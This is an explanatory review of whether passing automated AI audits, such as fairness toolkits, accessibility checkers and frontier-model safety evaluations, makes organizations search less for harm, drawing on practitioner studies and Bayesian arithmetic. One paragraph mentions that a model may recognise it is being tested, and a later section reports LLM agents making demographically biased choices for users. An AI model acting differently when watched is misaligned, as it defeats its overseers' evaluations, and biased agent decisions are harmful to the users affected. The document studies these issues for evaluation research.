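# Does passing an automated audit change how carefully organizations look for harm?

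## What automated audits are and why their effect on behaviour is hard to measure

In an automated audit, software takes a fixed set of measurements of an AI system, compares them with limits that someone chose in advance, and reports whether the system stays within those limits. Companies run such audits on programs that sort job applications or pick patients for extra care, and they run a different kind on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. After a system passes, people may stop looking for problems, carry on as they would have anyway, or look harder somewhere else. This choice matters because no set of measurements covers every way an AI system can hurt someone.

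### What an audit toolkit takes in and reports

An audit toolkit is software that runs a fixed set of measurements on an AI system and reports the results, often against a threshold. The best-known toolkits check for unfairness between groups of people. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) describes a free programming library of the same name, which began at Microsoft in 2018. The user supplies the true outcome for each person, the system's prediction, and a sensitive feature such as sex or race. The library splits the records by that feature, calculates a figure such as the error rate for each group, and shows the differences or ratios between groups. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a broader toolkit from IBM, which includes metrics for datasets as well as finished models, explanations of those metrics, and algorithms for reducing any bias found.

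Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, comes closest to giving a verdict. The user uploads data, picks the groups to protect and names one group as the reference. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, then divide each group's figure $M_g$ by the reference group's figure $M_r$ and count the system as fair if every such ratio satisfies

$$\tau \le \frac{M_g}{M_r} \le \frac{1}{\tau}$$

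where $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. Their example is the "80% rule", $\tau = 0.8$, which allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. Suppose a system wrongly flags 12% of the reference group. If it wrongly flags 14% of another group, the ratio is about 1.17 and the system is within bounds. At 18% the ratio is 1.5 and it is out of bounds, unless the user has set $\tau$ at 0.6, in which case 1.5 is acceptable too.

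A system passes a test if no measurement crosses the threshold that would count as a problem, and fails if at least one does. The value of a pass depends on the test's coverage and detection rate. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of harm that the test can register at all, and the detection rate is the probability that it flags a system that is in fact harmful. Fairlearn concentrates on allocation harms, where a system withholds an opportunity or resource from some people, and quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for one group than for another. A chatbot that writes demeaning things about a group could pass on both. Fairlearn's makers do not certify its coverage or its detection rate. Weerts and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee a system's fairness, and that the right outcome of an assessment is sometimes to argue against using the system at all.

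### How toolkits differ from other checks

A checklist is a list of questions that people answer about their own system, so what it covers depends on what they think of and are willing to write down. In a human-led audit, people decide what to examine and can change course when something looks odd, whereas a toolkit computes the same figures whatever the data look like. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) accordingly treats checklists, fairness software and third-party audits as separate types of "responsible AI tools", meaning anything that helps people deal with ethical problems while building or using AI.

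Audits also differ in who sees the result. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) distinguishes Fairlearn from other forms of assessment partly because using it produces no document for the public. When a system passes a toolkit's checks, the result is therefore initially private to the company, which decides how to use it. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look accountable or safe.

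An automated safety evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour that software, often another model, largely runs and scores. Developers apply it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The software tests the model directly instead of analysing a table of past decisions. It gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and produces a score and a transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did. A person who reads the transcript can notice things the score doesn't capture, so a team that has its score can still search much further or stop there. Unlike a loan-scoring formula, a frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The score also often has greater consequences, because several developers have written release rules around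 such tests. A gate is a rule that makes a release, or a deeper investigation, depend on a test result.

### Three possible effects, and two things that can go wrong

Search effort means the time, people, methods and range of harms that an organization puts into looking for problems. It can fall after a pass, for example if the team cancels planned user interviews. It can rise, because a quick routine check frees an analyst to study harms the software cannot detect, or because someone decides to look into a ratio of 1.24. It can also stay the same, either because a careful team files the result and continues with its plan, or because the organization was hardly searching to begin with and the toolkit only added a form. Sociologists of organizations call the second case decoupling, which means adopting a formal procedure while daily practice stays the same.

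Crowding out is a fall in other search effort caused by having an automated result. False assurance is more confidence that a system is harmless than the test result justifies. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them because they assume that a team stops searching when it trusts the pass too much. A manager may know that the test is narrow and still move two analysts to another project because the pass satisfied the only rule anyone was going to enforce. A team may also wrongly believe that its system is harmless and keep searching because company policy requires a second review. Crowding out can be sensible if a pass provides enough information to justify spending the hours elsewhere.

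In a software engineering experiment, automated reviews changed where developers looked for faults but did not detectably change their confidence. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 professional developers write 72 reviews of them. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review written by ChatGPT. When they started from an automated review, they mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged, commenting on 371 distinct lines across 24 reviews, against 484 in the 24 manual ones. The median share of planted faults found was 50% either way. The automated reviews had already pointed to 42% of the faults on average, so the developers added very little. Nor did they save time, taking a mean of 56 minutes against 42 for manual reviews, a difference that was not statistically significant.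 Their confidence in their reviews was about the same, at 3.7 against 3.5 on a five-point scale.

So the total effort held up while its range narrowed, and a study that recorded only hours would have missed the narrowing. The result applies only partly to audits. The automated reviews mostly listed faults, whereas a pass reports none, and a list may focus attention on those faults in a way that a clean result would not. The reviews also used GPT-4, which is long out of date, so the share of faults it caught is weak evidence about current tools.

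*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of misplaced confidence among users of a fairness dashboard called FairAware. In the study, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard to look for the group that a job-matching system treated worst, and 42 of the 70 identified it correctly. Participants' sense of having understood the tool correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their score on a test of understanding (0.26). The median score on that test after using the dashboard was 43%. Only time spent on the task predicted who would find the disadvantaged group. Confidence in one's understanding of a dashboard could plausibly lead to confidence that a system is harmless, but the two are not the same. The study consisted of a single online session with invented data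 and nothing at stake, and it did not measure whether the confident participants would have searched less afterwards.

### The experiment that would settle it

If companies whose systems passed an audit searched less for harm in the following months than companies whose systems failed, that would be weak evidence that passing caused the difference. Systems that pass may have fewer faults left to find, and teams careful enough to pass may have done their searching before the test. A fail also creates work, because somebody has to trace the fault. *Behavior Matters* (2024), a paper on changing how data scientists work, describes the same difficulty in separating an intervention's effect from other causes. It adds that the outcomes of interest may take a long time to appear. For example, a lender's fairness metrics can improve at first even if its lending does not stay fair.

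Random assignment deals with the first problem. Take a large number of comparable teams and give each the same AI system, with known harms planted in it, some inside the toolkit's coverage and some outside. One group of teams receives a pass, another a fail, and a third no result. Then record how much further searching each team does, leaving out the time spent on the toolkit itself, and which of the planted harms it finds. If $E$ is average search effort, the effect of a pass is

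$$E_{\text{pass}} - E_{\text{no result}}$$

and a negative number is crowding out. The group with no result is indispensable. Without it the researcher could only compare passes with fails, and a gap between those two might arise entirely because a fail pushes effort up. The same subtraction for harms found shows whether the lost effort was worth anything. To catch false assurance, the researcher would also ask every team how likely it thinks the system is to be harmless, and compare the answers with what the test could support.

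Researchers can assign passes at random without lying to participants by randomizing the threshold and reporting the true result to everyone. For example, a system with a ratio of 0.85 passes at a threshold of 0.8 and fails at 0.9.

The practical obstacles are worse, because few companies have dozens of comparable teams, and fewer still could lend them to a study. Planting harms in a live product would endanger real people, so the teams would have to audit a mock-up. A mock-up has no launch date or pressure from managers, which may be exactly what leads teams to treat a pass as permission to stop looking. Berman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between internal validity (confidence that the tool caused the change) and external validity (confidence that the finding holds elsewhere). They also point out that in most evaluations of responsible-AI tools, one person uses the software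 alone, although a team usually decides whether to keep looking.

Effort is the easier part to measure. Possible measures include the hours spent, the number of distinct kinds of harm a team considers, the methods it tries, the share of transcripts a person reads in full, and the outside experts it consults. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that at least the first two work in an experiment. They asked 29 practitioners to look for possible harms in their own projects, first without help and then after reading short stories about AI harm. Some, chosen at random, read generic stories, while the others read stories written to be concrete, severe and surprising. On the second task, the generic-story group spent 8.3 minutes and added an average of 0.31 new categories of harm, compared with 16.6 minutes and 1.38 categories for the other group.

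Such large differences from such a light intervention suggest that search effort responds easily to what people have just read. Nahar and colleagues tested stories, not audit results, so it remains unclear whether a line reading "no problems found" would reduce effort by as much. Their measures also have known weaknesses. Participants may take extra minutes because they are confused, or list many categories without thinking hard about any of them. A researcher sat with each participant, which probably made everyone more diligent than usual. Nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later, too few to tell whether any effect had lasted.

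### What researchers have measured instead

Most evaluations of these tools do not test whether passing an audit changes how carefully organizations look for harm. Berman and colleagues found 243 responsible-AI tools in late 2022, excluded 98 that did not fit their definition or were unavailable, and picked 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits. The researchers then read 37 publications about the 27 tools to see how they had been evaluated. Nine publications reported workshops, seven gave worked examples, seven used follow-up surveys, four offered illustrative case studies, and in three the developers described their own experience.

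Nearly all of this concerned usability, or how easily the intended users can work the tool. Berman and colleagues define effectiveness as how far one can establish that an intervention causes a desired outcome in a given context. They distinguish it from efficacy, which is whether the tool can produce the outcome under ideal experimental conditions. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two studied workshop guides, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot sessions. A third asserted that its workshop guide had an effect on society, and the fourth noted that measures drawn from users capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

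The sample was deliberately mixed and left out companies' unpublished evaluations, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. The imbalance is still large, and usability can be a poor proxy, since people may rely on a tool more because it is pleasant to use. One publication in the sample compared an automated tool with an interactive one and warned that the automated version might save time but reduce understanding, because users explored less. This warning, a side remark in a usability study, is similar to the worry that organizations look less carefully for harm after passing an audit.

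The evidence had changed only a little by 2026. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review also found that companies have adopted fairness toolkits much more widely since 2023, so practice has changed faster than the evidence about it. Interviews, such as those in a Delft study of 30 practitioners, are good at showing how people reason about a result and what their managers reward, but interviewees cannot reliably say how long they would have kept searching if the toolkit had reported nothing.

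Berman and colleagues attribute the shortage of experiments to limited resources and a lack of agreed measures, and add that the field has not worked out what a proper control group would be. No published study appears to have randomly assigned teams a passing result and then tracked how they searched for harm. Until one does, researchers have to infer the size of the effect from interviews, from what companies did when a law required an audit, and from industries that have had inspections for much longer.

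## What a pass shows, and when it is reasonable to stop looking

Whether a team is right to stop looking after a pass depends on how likely harm still is and how many resources another search would take. To estimate the likelihood of harm, the team needs to know what the test measures and how often it misses harm.

### What the fairness metrics measure

Audits of hiring software, including those that New York City requires, often report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 30% of the men who apply and 25% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 25/30, or about 0.83.

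The usual threshold is four-fifths, or 0.8, which comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to EEOC (2024), the agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact" on a group, and do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. However, they can still count a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may not count a larger one if it is based on only a few applicants.

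The impact ratio shows how far a system is from demographic parity, which holds when every group has the same selection rate. It takes no account of whether the applicants were qualified. A stricter standard, equalized odds, does. It holds when the system treats equally qualified people alike, so that for any two groups $a$ and $b$

$$P(\text{selected} \mid Y=y,\ G=a) = P(\text{selected} \mid Y=y,\ G=b)$$

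where $G$ is the person's group and $Y$ is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one. The equation has to hold for both values of $y$.

A system can have a perfect impact ratio and still fall far short of equalized odds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The system selects all 50 qualified men, 25 qualified women and 25 unqualified women. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the system selected every qualified man and only half of the qualified women. An employer that calculates only the impact ratio will miss this. It may also struggle to calculate equalized odds, because it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

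Even with a single metric, the result can depend on which records the auditor puts together. Here an employer fills two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.60 | Fail |
| Job B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 of 120 (23%) | 0.43 | Fail |
| Both jobs pooled | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 0.83 | Pass |

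Job A favours men and job B favours women, so the two gaps largely cancel out when the auditor pools the records. The gap in each job is statistically significant at the 5% level on a standard test for comparing two proportions, but the pooled gap is not. The gaps in each job don't prove discrimination, since the applicants may have differed in ways the table leaves out. But an investigator who saw the separate figures would have reason to look into both jobs, and one who saw only the pooled figure would not.

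The federal guidelines would catch this case because they assess each job separately. Within a single job, however, their "bottom line" rule allows much the same cancellation. If the total selection process for a job shows adverse impact, the employer should check every step, such as a written test or an interview. If it does not, EEOC and the other agencies will not usually expect the employer to check the individual steps, and will not usually take action over any one of them. They make exceptions, for example for height requirements and other criteria that courts have found unrelated to the job. Official US guidance has therefore told employers for nearly fifty years that they can usually stop looking after a pass.

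The guidelines may be withdrawn. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that their approach was inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law, and the government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations in July. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to finish rescinding its interpretive rules on the subject in November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Toolkits could still keep the 0.8 threshold, since it is only a software setting.

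### How likely harm is after a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that a system is harmful once it has passed. The inputs are the prior probability $\pi$ (how likely harm was before the test), the detection rate $d$, and the false-alarm rate $f$ (the probability that the test flags a harmless system).

Suppose that the prior is 20%, the detection rate 40% and the false-alarm rate 10%. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless. The test flags 80 of the harmful ones and passes the other 120. It also flags 80 harmless ones and passes 720. That makes 840 passes, of which 120, or 14.3%, are harmful. In symbols,

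$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.143$$

So the pass has lowered the probability of harm only slightly, from one in five to one in seven. A fail would have been stronger evidence, raising the probability to one in two, because half of the 160 flagged systems are harmful.

Now suppose the organization believes that the test detects 90% of harmful systems. It puts 0.9 into the formula instead of 0.4 and gets 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%. It has done the arithmetic and read the result correctly, but it has understated the risk by a factor of about five. This false assurance comes entirely from its mistaken belief about the test.

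The chance of harm after a pass also depends on the prior. A company may have little to base its prior on except how its earlier systems turned out. With the true detection rate of 40%, a pass leaves a 3.4% chance of harm if the prior was 5%, and a 40% chance if the prior was 50%. Two companies can therefore get the same pass from the same software and have good reason to act differently.

### When another review is worth its cost

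Suppose the organization can now pay for a further review, perhaps by outside experts. If $p$ is the probability that the system is harmful, $r$ the chance that the review finds an existing harm, $B$ the saving from finding it and $C$ the cost of the review, then the review is worth buying when

$$p \times r \times B > C$$

Suppose the review costs $50,000, finds an existing harm 70% of the time, and saves $1 million when it does. At a 14.3% probability of harm, the review is worth about $100,000, twice its cost. At 2.7%, it is worth about $19,000, so the organization would do better to stop. The review breaks even when the probability of harm is $50,000 / (0.7 × $1 million), or about 7.1%.

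With the figures used here, it makes sense to stop after a pass only if the test detects more than about 72% of harmful systems. If it detects 90%, stopping is the right decision, even though it will sometimes leave a harm in place. If it detects only 40%, stopping loses an average of $50,000 for each system that passes, because reviewing all 840 passes would cost $42 million, find 84 harmful systems and save $84 million.

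A researcher who found that organizations put less effort into looking for harm after passing an audit would need to know how good the audit was, and how good the organizations thought it was, before calling that a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the review finds 70% of the harms that got past the test. Those harms may be unusually hard to find, particularly if the reviewers use the same methods as the software. If the reviewers find less than 35% of them, the review isn't worth its price even at 14.3%. That is a reason to pay for a different kind of search, such as interviews with the people the system affects, before paying for a more thorough search of the same kind.

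A bigger difficulty is that the organization may not bear the full $1 million loss. When a hiring system wrongly rejects people, the applicants bear much of the cost. If the company would save only $300,000 by finding the harm, the review is worth $42,000 to it before the test and $30,000 after a pass. Both are below the $50,000 price, so the company wouldn't buy the review even without the pass. In that case, the harm goes undiscovered because the company had too little reason to look for it.

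### What a test cannot register

A toolkit that only compares error rates is exactly as likely to pass a chatbot that writes demeaning things about a group as one that doesn't. For this harm the detection rate is therefore no higher than the false-alarm rate, and putting $d = f$ into Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} = \pi$$

If a test cannot detect demeaning output, and the chance of such output was 20% beforehand, it is still 20% after one pass or a hundred. If the test detects a harm 90% of the time, the same 20% chance drops to 2.7% after one pass and to 0.3% after a second, independent one. Rerunning the same software on the same data is not an independent check, because it will produce the same answer.

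If harms tend to occur together, for instance because careless teams cause several kinds at once, then passing a test for one kind is some evidence, though weak, that the others are absent. But a company that wants to rely on this needs evidence that the harms do occur together, and the toolkit doesn't provide any.

Gaps in coverage can also explain how someone might honestly believe in a 90% detection rate when the true figure is 40%. Suppose a developer tests its software on the kinds of harm the software measures, and it flags 90% of those cases. Among 400 harmful systems in actual use, however, only 150 do harm of those kinds. The software flags 135 of the 150 and, through false alarms, 25 of the other 250, which makes 160 out of 400, or 40%. Of the 240 harmful systems that pass, 225 do harm in ways the software never measures. Improving the software on the kinds of harm it already measures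 would barely help, since flagging all 150 would raise the overall detection rate only to 44%.

### How much automated accessibility checkers find

To measure coverage, a researcher needs a reasonably complete list of the faults present. Such lists are rare for bias in AI systems, but they exist for websites. Programs called accessibility checkers scan web pages for barriers to disabled people, such as images with no text description for blind users. Most work from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a published standard of specific requirements called success criteria.

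*Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six automated checkers with human experts on nine pages from three Australian websites. Three experts examined each page independently, settled disagreements by majority and consulted an expert user who was legally blind. The experts found 650 violations. The checkers reported on between 23% and half of the success criteria, and each found between 14% and 38% of the actual violations. Using the best combination of checkers for each criterion would have raised this to 55%. The checkers that found the most violations also made more mistakes. About three in ten of the problems reported by the two most thorough checkers were not real.

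These are rates for individual faults, which differ from the detection rate for a whole system. The nine pages had around 70 violations each, so even a weak checker would find something wrong with nearly all of them on the first run. But if the websites' owners repaired every real fault that the best tool found, dismissed its false alarms and ran it again, it would report nothing new, with about 400 of the 650 violations still in place. A pass that a team gets by fixing whatever the tool lists is therefore weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

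Vigo and colleagues also assert that over-reliance on automated tests often leads people to set aside expert evaluation and user tests. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because they measured what the tools found and not what website owners did next. Karl Groves, in *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, attacked the study on other grounds, including its use of outdated tools. He argues that a checker has to examine the page as the browser finally assembles it, because that is what users encounter.

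Newer tools did about as well a few years later. The UK Government Digital Service made a web page with 143 deliberate accessibility barriers in 19 categories and ran ten common checkers on it. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) reports that the best tool found 37% of the barriers, or 41% counting prompts for a person to check something. One popular tool from Google found 17%. All ten together missed 42 barriers, or 29%, including links distinguished from other text only by colour. The team later expanded the test to 13 tools, using 142 barriers. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* reports that single tools in that test found between 13% and 40% outright.

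Planting the faults gives the researcher a complete list, but the percentages then depend on which faults the researcher chose. The team deliberately included barriers it expected the tools to miss, which lowered the scores. But a commenter, Steve Green, pointed out that the page had no date pickers, carousels or similar components, which cause many of the serious failures on real websites and which checkers handle badly. He worried that the results would give people too much confidence in the tools. Another commenter, Wilco Fiers, who helped run an international group on accessibility testing, objected that nobody designs checkers for such an unrealistic page. Anika Henke replied for the project that isolated faults are easier to test reliably and make the tools easier to compare. Vigo and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing faults by using real pages, but their list contains only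 the faults that three experts found.

More recent estimates for conventional checkers measure different things. *InterA11y* (2026) cites an analysis in which widely used checkers collectively covered only one-sixth of the success criteria, while *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites estimates that such tools reliably detect 30% to 57% of real failures. Both can be right because failures cluster in a few criteria. In the Australian study, five criteria accounted for 448 of the 650 violations. A checker that handles a few common problems well can therefore find a large share of all faults while missing most kinds of fault, and its high score doesn't help people affected by the rarer kinds.

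AI agents have pushed detection well above these levels. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) assigned a separate agent to each of 40 requirements and let it operate the page as a user would. The agents found 67 of 78 known problems, or 86%, compared with 36% for a leading rule-based checker. Only 56% of the problems they flagged were real, so somebody would have to sort through the results. A company that switched to such agents would have more reason to trust a pass than the older studies suggest, but only for the requirements the agents cover.

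### Bias in decisions that audits seldom examine

Bias audits of AI, and the laws that require them, mostly concern high-stakes decisions such as hiring. People now also use AI agents to book appointments, shop and send messages, which involves small decisions on the user's behalf. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in such decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had the language model GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then made the choice while playing 20 characters from each social group. The researchers compared groups by race, gender identity or political ideology, using the demographic parity difference, which is the highest group's rate of choosing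 an option minus the lowest group's.

They found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant difference, spread over all 17 of the survey's categories of activity. In one, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did. Any fairness toolkit would have flagged that difference of 75 percentage points, or ratio of 0.25, if someone had given it the data, but auditors seldom apply these toolkits to decisions of this kind. Coverage therefore depends on which decisions people check as well as on what the software can calculate.

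Small biases like this could add up. Across 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that kept assuming a Native American or Pacific Islander user would choose informal channels might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, and the user would have less evidence in a later dispute.

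The atlas can't supply a prior probability for Bayes' rule, because the researchers set out to collect biased cases. They discarded scenarios that showed little difference, rewrote failed ones up to three times, and did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. The model was also given each character's group explicitly, whereas a real agent might have to infer it. Still, the pattern appeared in other models too. When Alexander and colleagues reran 306 scenarios on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups came out in the same order in more than 92% of the scenarios.

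The researchers found hundreds of cases, then asked 500 US adults to compare them in pairs and pick the one that more deserved a review. The size of the gap predicted people's choices for political ideology but not for race or gender, so a toolkit that ranked cases by gap size would have produced a rather different list. People gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every character in a group did the same thing.

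But the participants also had blind spots. They often set aside differences they found realistic, including some that matched familiar stereotypes. They gave the lowest priority to gender identity, even where the gap was extreme. A scenario in which every non-binary character insisted on making their own name tag ranked 276th out of 306. Individuals barely agreed with one another, choosing the same case in 52.9% of repeated comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Alexander and colleagues recommend recruiting reviewers from the groups the cases portray and recording dissenting opinions alongside the overall ranking.

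## How practitioners act after using a toolkit or checklist

When researchers watched AI practitioners use fairness toolkits, people who had not been thinking about unfairness began to look for it, and many of them then accepted whatever the toolkit reported. There is much less evidence that toolkits stop people from looking for other harms. Most of the studies had no comparison group, and the researchers never gave anyone a passing result and then recorded how long they kept searching.

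### Before and after a toolkit tutorial

The most direct evidence comes from a Delft University of Technology study, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people who develop, deploy or evaluate machine-learning models, recruited between April and June 2022. Eleven already knew the Fairlearn toolkit and nine knew the AI Fairness 360 toolkit. The other ten had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness, which here means the differences between groups that a toolkit can calculate from a model's outputs.

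All participants first investigated whether machine learning could help a hospital save money by predicting which patients would return within 30 days. They described aloud what they would do with the hospital's data and why, and the researchers supplied ready-made code when a proposed step needed it. The 20 toolkit users could use their usual toolkit and finished after about an hour. The ten novices did the task without a toolkit, then had a tutorial on Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 and did a second task, in which an insurer wanted to predict who would make heavy use of medical services.

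Both datasets contained similar problems, some of which the researchers had added themselves. A toolkit could help with a few of them. In the hospital data, 74% of the patients were white, and region was so closely tied to race that deleting the race column would have achieved little. Toolkits do not measure other problems. Balayn and colleagues explain in a supplement that the 30-day limit had no clear justification, that the insurance data recorded race only as white or non-white, and that it is debatable whether an insurer should set prices by predicted need for care at all. Routine data cleaning could also cause problems. Most of the missing body weights in the insurance data belonged to women, so deleting incomplete records would have removed women disproportionately.

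On the first task, the novices did not think about algorithmic fairness unprompted. After the tutorial, they discussed how the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and suggested remedies. One could imagine running a quick check, finding something unexpected and deciding to explore it. Learning to use a toolkit was therefore followed by more searching among people who had not been looking at all. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence of an effect in either direction on attention to harms the toolkit does not cover.

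That last finding is weak evidence against crowding out. Ten people are too few to reveal a modest drop. Novices also tended to think of fewer harms than experienced participants did, so a toolkit had little to displace.

However, 12 of the study's 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. They applied every available metric without considering what it meant or whether it was appropriate, and declared a model satisfactory once some metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

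| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| More experienced | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Very experienced | 11 | 2 (18%) |

The behaviour in these studies that comes closest to stopping after a pass is declaring a model satisfactory because a few numbers look right. This seems to become rarer with experience, although the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would turn up about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). People who stay in the field for years may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

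Participants' statements about toolkits did not reliably show how they used them. More than half of the experienced participants worried that toolkits could narrow people's thinking or mislead them. But one participant who warned against the reasoning "My metric is good, so my model is good" also had "faith" in any toolkit that implemented its techniques correctly. A staff survey about box-ticking might therefore fail to identify the people who do it, because they could still give the right answers.

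The interviewers probably influenced the results too. During the tasks, they asked participants to explain each step and paid special attention to steps connected with harm. They didn't mention fairness at the start, and they asked about overlooked harms only after the novices had finished both tasks, so those questions can't explain the change between the tasks. One novice said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had, and that they would have missed some harms without the interviewers' questions. The tutorial also explained what algorithmic fairness is, and a lecture without any software might have worked just as well. A group that did both tasks without the tutorial would have helped separate these explanations.

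The setting was also unusually favourable to careful work. The participants were unpaid volunteers, most of whom came to learn about harm or to help science. They had no launch date or manager, and they mostly reported what they would do rather than doing it.

### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

A toolkit can narrow an investigation before it produces any result. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. They gave 11 practitioners data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and asked them to build a model that would help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. All 11 had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. In an hour-long interview, each participant then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to apply it to their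 own model while thinking aloud.

Seven of the 11 participants first set up the problem as predicting a number, such as a pupil's grade. Five switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits supported categories better. A category such as "needs tutoring" makes groups easier to compare, but it gives the same label to a pupil who is slightly behind and one who is failing everything. If the model worked badly for pupils who were failing everything, the toolkit could no longer show it. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine how they framed the problem.

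Most participants copied the toolkits' examples when writing code. Only one tried to reason through what their choice of metrics or sensitive features might imply. Copying example code is common and usually harmless, but these examples also contain someone else's decision about which groups and which kind of unfairness matter.

The participants were short of time and might have behaved differently at work, though they doubted it. A survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside the interviews supports their doubt. Of the 24 practitioners who answered the relevant question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it, so those who reached the later questions probably cared about fairness more than most.

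Toolkits didn't cause every mistake. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make their model fair by deleting or ignoring such features, without considering that other columns might reveal the same information. They made this error while exploring the data and preparing the problem. A toolkit that compared results for boys and girls could have exposed it.

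### Automation bias

Interpretability tools show how much each input contributed to a model's predictions. Although they don't issue passes, their neat charts can make a faulty model look sensible. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether analysts would notice the faults. They altered data from the 1994 US census to imitate common errors, then used it to train models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average, because analysts often fill in missing values with an average.

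Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a dataset with one of two tools and answered questions designed to bring out six common problems. On average they identified 2.5 of the six, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four noticed something odd about age 38, and only one noticed that the data contained three different names for a federal employee. Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with the tool, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test was almost certain to agree because it used the same corrupted data.

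Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed a random half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't simply accepting what they saw. But they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready.

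Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those without one. They also often followed the aid's wrong instructions when accurate instruments showed something else.

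People do much the same with AI models. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites research by Bussone and colleagues in which users of medical decision software tended to rely on its recommendations more than on their own expertise. Showing people how a model works doesn't necessarily help. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which too much detail about a model could lead people to follow it when it was wrong, because they had more information than they could take in.

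Stopping the search after a system passes would be an error of omission if the system was harmful and searching further would have been worthwhile. The Delft participants who declared a model satisfactory based on a few metrics fit this description fairly well. So do the developers in Tufano and colleagues' code-review experiment, who mostly kept to the lines the automated review had flagged. The practitioners who turned grades into categories do not fit, because their toolkit had not yet produced any output for them to accept.

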